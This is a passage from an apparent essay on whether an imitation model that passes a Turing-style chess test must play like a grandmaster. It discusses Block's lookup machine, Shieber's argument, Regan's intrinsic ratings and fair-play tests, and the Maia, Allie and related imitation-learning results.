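2. They keep the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible. For consistency, they might write the replies that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would give.
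3. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line.
4. After each further sentence, the machine finds a conversation that matches everything so far and continues from there.

The machine would give sensible answers for the whole hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. They could prepare for a test of any fixed length in the same way.

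Block roughly estimates that an hour of conversation would require 10^1500 stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his counterexample need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. A judge could make the test longer, but people couldn't pass a test lasting 500 years either. He also suggests a smaller machine that combines a limited store of replies with some general tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. It might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

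*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the lookup machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is correct, the example doesn't show that two systems could behave alike but differ in intelligence.

### A chess player made of stored replies

Chess is easier to store than conversation because the rules limit each player's choices. If a player always has about 30 legal moves, there are roughly 30^80, or 10^118, possible games of 40 moves by each side. A lookup machine needs to store only one reply to each sequence of moves by the opponent, which takes about 30^40, or 10^59, replies. If the opponent always chooses among three reasonable moves each turn, the number falls to about 2 × 10^19.

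| Opponent's choices at each turn | Replies needed for a 40-move game | Moves fully covered by 10 million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (all legal moves) | about 10^59 | 4 |
| 3 (reasonable moves only) | about 2 × 10^19 | 14 |

If 2,000 grandmasters each supplied one reply per second, they would still need about 300 million years to fill the smaller store. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a machine that looked up positions instead of sequences would need fewer entries.

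A memorised set of openings is much more practical. With 10 million replies taken from grandmasters, a machine could play the first 14 moves of many games exactly as a grandmaster would. If a judge's 250 samples all came from those moves, they would cover the openings of almost 18 games, and the judge would learn nothing about how the machine plays afterwards. Complete games are more informative, because in a 40-move game the machine would have to play 26 moves without memorised replies. This matters for language models, which may recall openings from their training text.

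### How well it scores and how it chooses

If someone built the complete store, with a grandmaster's choice for every situation, the machine would score as many points as a grandmaster, but Block would still deny that it was intelligent. "Competence" can mean how well a system will score or how it produces its moves. Barnett and Besiroglu's chess claim requires only the first meaning, so Block's conclusion, even if correct, doesn't count against it.

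Block illustrates the difference with an example. Jones, who needs no skill at chess, plays two leading grandmasters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves onto the second board and the second grandmaster's replies onto the first. Block argues that such brilliant play is no evidence of Jones's intelligence.

Jones's results, however, are respectable. The same game takes place on both boards, so he either wins one and loses the other or draws both. Either way, he averages 0.5 points per game against two of the world's best players, and he plays only grandmasters' moves. By score alone, he is their equal while the arrangement lasts.

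If one grandmaster leaves, Jones has no moves to copy and his score drops sharply. The memorised openings also fail once an opponent departs from them. How a player produces moves affects whether the same results will continue under new conditions, though it doesn't change the points already scored. Block's objection therefore matters to the chess claim when someone uses a sample of games to predict results in different games.

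### Shieber's argument from length

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that no physically possible machine could pass by memorisation alone, even in a short test. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party asks another unpredictable questions until the chance that the answers are lucky guesses becomes negligible.

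Shieber first explains how a sample can show a general capacity. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random land in the red part of a board, that part probably covers more than half of it. Similarly, suppose a machine gives sensible responses in at least 75% of k randomly chosen tests. The probability of this happening if it could handle fewer than half of all possible tests is less than

e^(−k/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 140 million for 300. (Shieber gives 1 in 10^10 for 300, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

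The chess example provides far fewer tests. If each of its six or so games counts as one, the formula guarantees only that the probability is below 69%. By exact calculation, a machine that passes half of all tests has an 11% chance of passing at least five out of six. Handling half of all cases is also too low a standard for a grandmaster. Even a player who finds a sound move 99% of the time will make at least one unsound move in about a third of 40-move games.

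Shieber then turns to memory. A machine that knew the questions in advance would need to store only the answers to those questions. If it has to be ready for any question, the storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the test. He estimates the length at which this becomes physically impossible:

1. The smallest region that could hold one bit is about 10^−35 metres across, so a cubic metre holds at most about 10^105 bits.
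2. The part of the universe that could affect any given place has a volume of less than about 10^79 cubic metres, assuming that the universe is 15 billion years old.
3. Multiplying these figures gives 10^184 bits, which Shieber raises to 10^200 to be safe.
4. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 670, so a test containing more than 670 bits of information has more possible versions than the universe could store.
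5. English carries about one bit per character. The test therefore needs about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

A later physical principle lowers the storage limit to about 10^120 bits, which makes the necessary test even shorter. The conclusion also holds even if this estimate is far off. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, a test of 800 words would be enough.

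The estimate assumes that the questioner may ask anything and that the machine can't know the questions in advance. A chess opponent has far fewer options. With 30 choices per turn, the opponent would need about 81 moves to exceed a store of 10^120 bits. With three reasonable choices per turn, it would take about 250 moves. The match with the figure in Barnett and Besiroglu's example is a coincidence. Those moves would also have to come in a single game, because a lookup machine returns to the start of its store whenever a new game begins. An ordinary 40-move game is too short for Shieber's limit to rule out a memorising player, although the practical difficulty of filling the store does rule one out.

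Another weakness is that the argument rules out only memorisation. Shieber claims to have answered Block, not to have proved that every machine that passes is intelligent. A hybrid like Block's could pass by combining some stored replies with modest general skill. If a chess model lacks grandmaster strength, it is most likely a somewhat weaker player, and no limit on storage rules that out.

### Reading games and choosing positions

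Shieber points out that someone who reads the record of a test learns less than the person who asked the questions. The reader can't be sure the questions were unpredictable. A developer could publish a conversation confined to subjects the program handles well or, in chess, a selection of the model's best games.

Even when the records are honest and complete, a judge who chooses the positions can learn more from the same number of moves. Suppose that a model plays exactly like a grandmaster except in one type of endgame, which accounts for 2% of its moves. In those positions a grandmaster finds the right move 90% of the time and the model 60%. Each such position gives an ideal judge an average of

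0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31 nats

A judge who reads finished games meets one of these positions in every 50 moves, so the average evidence is 0.0062 nats per move. By the sequential test formula, this judge needs about 280 moves to reach 90% confidence, while a judge who sets only endgames of this type needs about six. Allowing for overshoot would raise both figures somewhat. The same model's k-performance is therefore above 250 for the first judge and below 10 for the second.

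This advantage depends on the judge knowing which types of position to test. If the judge has to try many types, and to test each one carefully enough to avoid false alarms, much of the advantage disappears. But a judge who is free to choose positions can always ask for ordinary games instead, so this freedom can't make the best available test worse.

Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowdown factor with judges who only read. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% confident about whether a person or a model wrote it. Because the volunteers would have no control over the content, the results would not show how quickly they could identify the model by asking it questions.

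Chess opponents partly choose what a game tests, because they steer it towards positions that they expect to suit them. Games against strong and varied opponents therefore test more of a model's play than games against weak ones.

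## How much one game reveals about a player's strength

Databases hold millions of human games along with the players' ratings, so we can check how closely moves and strength are connected. The moves of one game leave an uncertainty of several hundred points in a player's rating, so a model could pass for a grandmaster in one game and still be much weaker. If one game fixed the rating to within 50 points, a model that passed would have to be nearly as strong as a grandmaster.

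### Turning the quality of moves into a rating

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) estimate a player's strength from the quality of the player's moves instead of game results. Their method starts with a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions by searching through possible continuations.

1. The engine scores up to 50 legal moves in each position, in units of a pawn.
2. For each move, the method calculates δ, the amount by which the move is worse than the engine's first choice. It shrinks δ when one side is already ahead, because players then seem to care less about small differences.
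3. A formula converts these values into the probability that a player of a given skill would choose each move.
4. Regan and Haworth fit the formula to games between players with known ratings, from 1600 to 2700. This shows which settings of the formula correspond to which rating.

The formula is

p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), where y_i = e^(−(δ_i/s)^c)

Here p_0 is the probability of the engine's first choice, p_i is the probability of move i, and the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. The two settings describe the player. A small s ("sensitivity") means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c ("consistency") means the player seldom chooses a poor one.

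Suppose a level position offers only two sensible moves, one 0.2 pawns worse than the other. The formula gives the better move a probability of 73% with the settings for players rated 2500, and 70% with the settings for players rated 2200.

To rate a new set of games, Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, finds the values of s and c that fit those games best. He then calculates the average error that a player with these values would make in a fixed set of world championship positions, and converts it to the Elo scale:

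rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

A difference of 100 rating points therefore corresponds to only about 0.0065 pawns per move, after the adjustment for positions where one side is ahead.

The method leaves out each player's first eight moves, repeated positions, and positions where one side leads by more than three pawns. According to Regan, about 30 important decisions remain in an average game. The table shows how often players at four rating levels chose the engine's top choice in games from 2006 to 2009.

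| Rating | Share matching the engine | Matches expected in 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 16.9 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 15.9 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 14.5 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 12.9 |

Over thousands of decisions, the share of moves that match the engine's choice rises steadily with a player's strength. But in a single game, a player rated 2500 can expect only about 1.4 more matches than one rated 2200, while each player's count typically varies by about 2.7 by chance. If we compared one game by each, the weaker player would match the engine at least as often about 40% of the time.

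A judge who only counted these matches would need about 380 decisions on average, or about 13 games (500 moves), to tell the 2200 player from the 2500 player with 90% confidence. For this judge, a player 300 points below grandmaster level would have a k-performance twice that of the model in Barnett and Besiroglu's example. A judge who also considered how bad the moves that didn't match were would need fewer decisions.

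### The margin of error for a game and for a tournament

Regan gives a 95% range with each estimate. Early tests suggested these ranges were too narrow, so he also gives ranges 1.4 times as wide. This table shows the wider ranges.

| Games | Decisions | Estimated rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobby Fischer, match against Bent Larsen, 1971 | 178 | 2830 | 2323–3336 |
| Fischer, world championship match, 1972 | 680 | 2650 | 2434–2867 |
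| All players, Wijk aan Zee tournament, 2012 | 6,092 | 2723 | 2664–2782 |

Fischer won all six games of his match against Larsen, and six games is about 250 moves. Even so, the range for his estimated rating runs from well below the usual grandmaster standard to far above any human rating. The much narrower range for Wijk aan Zee describes the average level of the whole field, not any one player.

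Regan's tables do not include single games, but we can estimate the margin of error for one by assuming that it shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions. Scaling from the figures for strong players with about 130 to 700 decisions gives a margin of roughly 500 to 1,200 points either way for a game of 30 decisions. Even with a 500-point margin, a game that looked like the work of a 2550 player would be compatible with any rating from 2050 to 3050. For 250 moves, of which perhaps 190 would count as decisions, the margin is still roughly 200 to 500 points, which is similar to the shortfall of about 300 points that the mathematics allows for the ideal judge.

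Results from the 2011 Canadian Open show how misleading a sample of this size can be. Zenyuk, rated 2222 by FIDE, received an estimate of 2790 from 229 decisions, and Bojkov, rated 2544 by FIDE, received 2154 from 219. These are extreme cases from a list of 31 players, and Zenyuk's Canadian rating, 2429, was higher than the FIDE one. But the estimates vary widely across the whole list, with a standard deviation of 218 points, compared with 92 for the players' Canadian ratings.

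Some of this variation is real, because people play better on some days than others. Regan's estimate for Garry Kasparov in the 1984 world championship match is 2487 over the first nine games and 3042 over the next twenty, and the 95% ranges don't overlap. Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, distinguishes how well people did from how well they will do. Even a perfect assessment of one game would show only how well the player did, which isn't enough to support a claim about how well they will play.

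But these margins come from one method, and an ideal judge could do better. Regan and Haworth's formula uses only the engine's scores and treats each decision as independent, even though players often follow a plan over several moves. The engine is also an imperfect standard. Regan and Haworth put its strength at 2650 to 2700 with the settings they used, which is no better than the best players it is used to assess.

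### Predicting ratings from single games

Machine learning can use more of the information in a game. In *Predicting Chess Player Rating Based on a Single Game*, Tijhuis, Mavromoustakos Blom and Spronck (2023) observe that experienced players can roughly judge someone's strength from one game, and ask how accurately a computer could do it. "Finding Elo", a competition on the data science site Kaggle, set the same task.

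*Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (Omori and Tadepalli, 2024) describes a neural network that estimates both players' ratings after every move. The data were 1.2 million games played between April 2021 and July 2024 on Lichess, a free chess site, with a fifth set aside for testing. One part of the network processes each board position, and another combines the positions, in order, with the time left on the clock.

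The table shows the average error in rating points. The last column is the error from guessing the average rating every time.

| Type of game | Moves and clock times | Moves only | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 182 | 239 | 346 |
| Bullet (under about 3 minutes per player) | 182 | 274 | 340 |
| Classical (25 minutes or more) | 151 | 185 | 246 |

The judge in the chess example sees moves but no clock, so the middle column applies. Even in slow games, where moves give the best indication of strength, the typical error was 185 points, only about 60 points better than guessing the average. Using the moves cut the squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, to about half that of guessing. The network also saw both players' moves, which helped because Lichess usually pairs people of similar strength.

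Part of the remaining error comes from the ratings themselves. A player who has recently improved may have a rating that is too low, and Omori and Tadepalli suggest that in some games the network's estimate may be closer to the player's true strength than the official rating is. A larger network trained on more games might also be more accurate. The error of 239 points therefore doesn't prove that the moves contain no further information about strength.

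The results are least informative about grandmasters. The average rating in the data is 1514, and Lichess ratings are on a different scale from FIDE's. Omori and Tadepalli do not report how many players held titles, but at least a few were very strong. In one bullet game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network estimated both at about 1460, which was too low by about 1,460 and 1,700 points. Its training data included few games at that level, and its estimates were close to the average.

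Regan and Haworth's data are better in this respect because they include tournament games at normal speed between players rated 2500, 2600 and 2700, which are all high enough ratings for the grandmaster title.

### Recognising players by their style

A judge can also tell players apart for reasons unrelated to strength. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a neural network to identify who played a set of games. The network converts each game into a list of numbers, so that games by the same person have similar lists, and averages the lists for each player. It then compares 100 games by an unknown player with 100 known games by each candidate.

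The network identified the right player from 2,844 candidates 86% of the time when the first 15 moves of each game were left out, and 98% of the time when they were included.

These players were rated between 1000 and 2000, so the network might have relied partly on differences in strength. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only players rated near 1900, and the network identified 92.6% of them. This shows that people of nearly equal strength can play in recognisably different ways. Similarly, a chess model might be as strong as a grandmaster and still have a low k-performance because of its habits.

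Style can also strengthen the argument. A k-performance of 250 limits the total evidence an ideal judge gets from each move. If most of that evidence comes from harmless habits, less of it can come from weaknesses, so the model must be closer to grandmaster strength than the general bound requires. This correction can't be made from k alone, because k does not separate evidence of style from evidence of weakness.

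The network was less accurate with strong players, at 31% for players from the top of the Lichess and Chess.com leaderboards, a group that included the world champion, with 2,157 candidates. The network was trained on amateurs' games, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that grandmasters lack individual styles. Adding 2,844 amateurs to the candidates reduced the accuracy by less than one percentage point. McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that the network represents strong players differently from amateurs. So the moves do separate players by level, at least when the network is given 100 games.

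### Why some moves reveal more than others

The number of moves a judge sees is a poor measure of how much the judge learns. Opening moves, for example, reveal a lot about who is playing but little about how well, because even a weak player can memorise a grandmaster's first moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that a simple comparison of five opening moves per game identified 93% of players, whereas five moves starting from move 16 identified only about a quarter.

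Forced recaptures reveal even less. If an opponent takes a queen and the only sensible reply is to take back, almost everyone will. Positions that are already won or lost also reveal little, because many moves lead to the same result.

Choices between reasonable moves provide some evidence, but not much. In the earlier position, where players rated 2500 find the better move 73% of the time and players rated 2200 find it 70% of the time, an ideal judge gains about 0.0016 nats. A position with a difficult winning move can provide far more. If the stronger player would find it 80% of the time and the weaker player 50%, the average evidence is

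0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats

This is as much as about 140 of the smaller choices provide. One game may contain several such positions, and another may contain none.

Regan and Haworth's formula cannot identify these positions, because it measures how much a wrong move worsens a player's position but not how hard the right move is to see. It treats a forced recapture and a hidden winning move alike if the alternatives are equally bad. They propose adding the engine's scores from shallower searches, since a move that looks good only after a deep search is probably hard for a person to find.

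The few positions that matter most can also decide the result. Keren (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* by playing the engine Stockfish against itself. Both sides played at a 1500 level, except that a full-strength version, nominally rated 3190, chose a few of White's moves. Each average is based on a million games.

| Strong moves by White | Average score for White |
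|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One, in a random position | 0.51 |
| Five, in random positions | 0.59 |
| One, in a well-chosen position | 0.71 |
| Two, in well-chosen positions | 0.82 |

One well-chosen move per game is worth about 150 rating points by the Elo formula, and two are worth about 255. A single strong move in a random position makes almost no difference, which suggests that a game's outcome depends heavily on a few positions.

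Keren expects the benefit to be smaller for people, because they convert advantages into wins less reliably than the engine does. He estimates that a person who played one well-chosen strong move would score 0.63, a gain of about 85 points. The experiments also involved players far below grandmaster level, where opportunities for improvement are common.

Keren studied added good moves rather than added mistakes, but the same reasoning suggests that a model could lose many points through one wrong decision per game. If it played 39 moves as a grandmaster would and failed only in the position that mattered most, the game record would look mostly normal. To notice the mistake, a judge would have to recognise that position and know what a grandmaster would have played there.

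### How much play a fair-play test needs

Chess organisations use the quality of moves to look for players who get help from an engine. Unlike the chess judge, they look for play that is too good, but they also have to decide how much evidence is enough.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, describe the test that Regan developed and FIDE uses. For each position, Regan's formula gives the probability r that a player with a certain rating would choose the engine's first move. The test compares the expected number of matches with the actual number:

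z = (actual matches − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how much the number of matches usually varies by chance. According to Turk and Polson, officials take notice when z is above about 4. Chance alone would produce such a value about once in 30,000 tests. The threshold has to be high because officials test many players, and some honest ones will have unusually good results.

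The formula also gives the number of games needed for the average value of z to reach the threshold of 4. If a player matches the engine ten percentage points more often than expected, and each decision has roughly an even chance of matching, it takes about 400 decisions, or 13 games. If the difference is only five points, it takes about 1,600 decisions, or 53 games. By the same standard, it would take about 58 games to show that a player rated 2200 was matching the engine less often than a 2500 player should.

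The judge in the chess example can be less cautious than an official who might accuse someone of cheating. But even at the 90% confidence used in the earlier calculation, detecting this gap from engine matches alone would take 13 games.

Turk and Polson tested a different method, which updates the evidence after each game and uses both when accurate moves occur and how many there are. They tested it on simulated players, designed so that average accuracy was a poor guide to who was getting help. The results therefore show how the method behaves, but not how easily it would catch real cheats.

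Given one honest game and one assisted game, the method ranked the assisted game as more suspicious 71% of the time when the help was extensive and 53% of the time when it was slight, which is only slightly better than guessing. Over matches of up to 60 games, it detected extensive help in 98% of matches, after a median of 14 games. It detected moderate help in 46% of matches and slight help almost never. It flagged none of 400 honest matches.

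### Where human records stop being a guide

All the ratings, formulas and networks above depend on regularities in human play. A person who plays endgames like a 2500 player is usually at least strong in the opening and middlegame, because people learn these skills together. We can therefore use one part of a person's play to help estimate their strength in the rest. But an imitation model may have learned some parts of the game much better than others, depending on its training data.

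A network trained on human games to estimate playing strength could overrate or underrate a model. If the players in its training data who knew a certain opening well were usually strong, the network may associate that opening with strength. A model that had memorised the opening would then receive a high estimate before making a decision of its own. One strange but harmless move might wrongly lower the estimate.

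Keren's comparison of engine and human games shows that players with the same nominal rating can have different weaknesses. He looked at positions where White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, based on earlier engine games. The engine set to 1500 went on to average 0.81, while people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess averaged 0.64. Some of the difference may arise because the two rating scales differ. Keren attributes it to human calculation errors and time pressure, which need not affect a program in the same way.

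Stockfish plays at a lower level by choosing randomly among weaker moves, whereas an imitation model learns its mistakes from people. The imitation model's errors may therefore be closer to human ones, at least in positions like those in its training data. Records of human play cannot show how closely the model's errors match human ones, or how well it plays in unfamiliar positions.

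## How strong chess models are when trained to copy human players

Several research groups have trained models to imitate human games and measured how well the models play. At club level, the models play about as well as the people they copy, and sometimes better. Against opponents rated 2500 on Lichess, the versions without search performed 240 to 360 rating points below their opponents. These studies are the closest to a direct test of the chess argument, but they measure resemblance mainly by move-matching accuracy (the share of positions in which a model's top choice is the move the human played) rather than by k-performance.

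### Maia and the players it copies

Maia is a family of nine neural networks that Reid McIlroy-Young and other researchers introduced in 2020. Each network learned from Lichess games between players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each predicts the human's move from the current position in a single pass, without search.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested three of the networks, each trained on roughly 10 million games. The 1100 network matched 51.1% of the moves of players in its own rating band, the 1500 network 52.4%, and the 1900 network 53.2%. These figures exclude the first few moves of each game and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

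Even a perfect model of human players would match well short of 100% of their moves, because players choose different moves in the same position. Where they split 60–40 between two moves, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. Nobody knows the highest possible match rate for chess as a whole, so a figure of 53% doesn't show how far a model is from it.

Public versions of Maia also play on Lichess, where they have earned ratings. From these, Jacob and colleagues conclude that the weakest networks, at a low temperature, appear to play better than the people they imitate. The 1900 network is clearly weaker than a typical player in its band, by hundreds of Elo points, except in bullet games, where people have little time to calculate. From the lowest band to the highest, the human players improve by 800 points and the networks by far less, even though the networks match a slightly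 larger share of the players' moves.

### A small gain in matching and a large gain in strength

Jacob and colleagues suspected that the missing ingredient was planning, so they added search to Maia. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores the more promising continuations further than the others. It works as follows:

1. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the likely result of the game.
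2. The program follows one line of play into the future. At each turn in that line, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1). Q is the average result the move has led to so far, P is the probability that a human would play it, n is how often the program has already explored it, and N is the total number of explorations from that position.
3. When the line reaches a new position, the program asks the network for the likely result and updates the averages for the moves along the way.
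4. After 50 of these explorations, it chooses a move according to how often it explored each one.

The constant c controls how closely the program keeps to human habits. With a very large c, it plays like the network without search, and with a small c, it chooses moves that seem to lead to good results. The network also learned its estimates from human games, so search adds no outside knowledge of chess except the rules.

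The table shows the results for the 1900 network. The scores come from 1,000 games at each setting, and the Elo formula converts them into rating differences.

| Setting of c | Human moves matched | Score against unaided Maia | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 0.72 | about 165 |
| 5 | 54.0% | 0.80 | about 235 |
| 2 | 54.3% | 0.88 | about 345 |
| 1 | 53.8% | 0.92 | about 430 |
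| 0.5 | 52.4% | 0.94 | about 490 |

Most settings made the program both stronger and more like a human. With c at 2, it gained about 345 rating points and matched 1.1 percentage points more of the human moves, which is less than half a move in a 40-move game. A judge who only counted how often each version matched human moves would need about 7,200 moves, or 180 games, to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. A judge who saw the results of games between them would need about six games.

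How often a version matches human moves is also a poor guide to its strength. Settings 10 and 1 match almost the same share of human moves but differ in strength by about 265 points. The strongest version matches fewer human moves than the network without search.

These rating differences come from games between two versions of the same program and might be smaller against other opponents. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people. Other results from the experiment support their explanation that strong players plan ahead. For players rated 1900, search improved matching by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. Search also helped more when the networks predicted the moves of stronger players. Grandmasters have far more time in tournament games, so a model without search may resemble them less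 closely than it resembles online players.

The same experiment worked in Go. The researchers trained a network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on about 6,500 later ones. Without search, the network matched 57.8% of the professionals' moves. With search and c at 2, it matched 58.5% and scored 0.88 against the network without search. With c at 1, it matched 58.1% and scored 0.95. According to Jacob and colleagues, pure imitation programs for Go had never got beyond mid-level expert play on online servers, even when trained on games by the best players.

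In Go, too, strong play need not resemble expert play. Three versions of KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, ranged from strong amateur to superhuman but matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves, far fewer than the weaker imitation network.

### Allie's games against human opponents

Maia's highest rating band ends at 1999, well below grandmaster level. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie to imitate players across the full range of Lichess ratings. The training data were 91 million blitz games from 2022 (usually three to five minutes per player), with roughly equal numbers from each rating band.

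Like a language model predicting the next word, Allie predicts the next move from the two players' ratings and all the moves so far. It also predicts how long a human would think about that move and who will win. The ratings let it imitate players of a chosen level. Without search, it matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia when the researchers used the network nearest to each player's rating.

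Zhang and colleagues then had Maia and four versions of Allie play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version of Allie chose moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, and another always played the move it predicted as most likely for a 2500-rated player. The other two used the kind of search that Jacob and colleagues had added to Maia, with an average of 50 explorations per move. One searched the same amount on every move, while the adaptive version searched in proportion to the predicted time a human would spend on the move.

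To measure how well each program matched its opponents' strength, the researchers grouped the opponents into 200-point bands. In each band they took the difference between the program's performance rating and the opponents' average rating.

| Program | Average mismatch | Largest mismatch | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
| Allie, moves drawn from its probabilities | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
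| Allie, top choice at the 2500 setting | 328 | 677 | 2260 |
| Allie, equal search on every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

All three programs without search did progressively worse against stronger opponents. Maia and the version of Allie that drew moves from its probabilities were about even with players rated below 2100, but against players above 2400 they scored only 12.5% and 11.1%. The version that always played its top choice lost 75% of its games against those players. (Its large average mismatch is partly by design, because it aimed at 2500 strength even against beginners.)

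Adaptive search raised Allie's performance against players rated 2500 by about 390 points, while its overall move-matching accuracy rose from 55.7% to 55.9%. Searching equally on every move gave virtually the same accuracy as adaptive search but performed 210 points worse at this level. Unlike the experiment with Maia, this one used human opponents, so the large gain in strength isn't limited to games between versions of one program. The overall accuracy figures understate the improvement in matching the strongest players, because those players are a small part of the test set and adaptive search improved matching mainly above 2300.

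Some opponents complained that Allie blundered late in the game, although its move-matching accuracy was highest in that phase. Both may be true because late positions often have an obvious move, which raises the average accuracy, while a few difficult positions decide the result.

Zhang and colleagues describe the adaptive version as having grandmaster strength, citing 2500 as the usual rating threshold. But Allie's opponents had Lichess blitz ratings, which use a different scale from FIDE's. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, lists six Lichess accounts belonging to known grandmasters, rated from 2697 to 3121. These players are better known than most grandmasters and may be stronger, but the list suggests that 2500 on Lichess is below typical grandmaster level.

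Even if the adaptive version of Allie were that strong, it would not support the chess argument, because search makes it choose moves partly for their expected results, although Allie learned only from human games. The version that only reproduces human moves was about 360 points weaker than the players it was imitating.

### How a copy can outplay the players it learned from

The weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the humans they imitate, so imitation does not always produce weaker play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens. (This is not the Zhang who led the work on Allie.) They trained networks of 50 million parameters, each on 2023 Lichess games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the text of each game, with no board, rules or ratings.

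Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker levels. At a temperature near zero, both the 1000 network and the 1300 network reached a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of 0.95, so the 1000 network would easily beat anyone whose games it had learned from. The 1500 network did not exceed its 1500 limit. These ratings rely on an estimate, based on games against Maia, of how Stockfish's levels compare with human players.

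Lowering the temperature removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but not a mistake that most players share. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among four bad ones. A network that learned these habits perfectly would also play the best move 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. This makes the most popular move more likely, and near zero the network almost always plays it, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the players.

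Zhang and colleagues also prove that imitation alone cannot produce this improvement. In their model, several experts each supply an equal share of the moves in every position. A perfect imitation plays each move as often as the experts do on average, so its average reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's. To do better, the network has to choose moves with different probabilities than the experts do on average. Zhang and colleagues note that this result might not hold if some experts supplied more of the moves in certain positions, since the network could then give more weight to whoever was best there.

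An ideal judge would notice the departure. The table gives the results of the sequential test for the example position, at 90% confidence and allowing for overshoot.

| Temperature | Best move played | Evidence per position (nats) | Positions an ideal judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.88 | 66% | 0.007 | about 250 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.23 | about 10 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.49 | about 5 |

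A k-performance of 250 leaves room for some improvement. If every position were like this one, the model could find the best move 66% of the time instead of 60%, and the ideal judge would still need 250 moves to identify it. So Barnett and Besiroglu's model might be "possibly greater" than a grandmaster if its only departure from human play is a slightly lower temperature. The large gains in the experiment came from a temperature near zero, and a model that always plays its top choice is easy to identify. People play Allie's top choice about 56% of the time, so for a judge who knows Allie's top choices, the odds that the player is the program are about 10 to 1 after four such moves in a row.

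The majority vote also seems to help less as the players get stronger. It added about 500 points for the network trained on players below 1000, about 200 for players below 1300, and nothing for players below 1500. Allie gained about 125 points against opponents rated 2500 by playing its top choice, but remained 240 points short. Zhang and colleagues link the 1500 network's failure to a lack of diversity in its training games. Another explanation is that beginners often miss moves that other beginners can see, whereas a strong player may calculate a move that most players would miss and a vote would therefore discard.

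*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of mistakes "skill denoising" and names two other ways a model can surpass its sources: skill selection and skill generalization. It studies these with simulated experts and a made-up body of knowledge, so it does not show whether skill selection or skill generalization operates at grandmaster level in chess.

### Learning from an engine instead of from people

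Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) provide strong evidence in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that a network can play at grandmaster level without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess but ignored the moves that people had chosen. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion evaluations, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict them. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted value, without exploring any continuation.

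Against people on Lichess, this program reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is within the range of the six grandmaster accounts. Allie's versions without search performed at 2136 and 2260 against opponents rated 2500. Both programs are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and are of similar size. The main difference is what they learned to predict. A network can therefore store much of what search would find if its training data include how good each move is, but human games only show which moves people played.

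The same network was rated 2299 against other programs on Lichess, almost 600 points lower. The two ratings come from separate groups of opponents, so the same number may represent different strengths in each. Computer opponents may also be better at punishing the network's tactical mistakes. A rating earned against one kind of opponent can be a poor guide to results against another, so a claim that a model plays like a grandmaster needs to specify the opponents.

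The network was also weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy is not yet achievable. This is consistent with the doubt that Foster and colleagues' theory raises about whether a network without search can represent an expert that searches.

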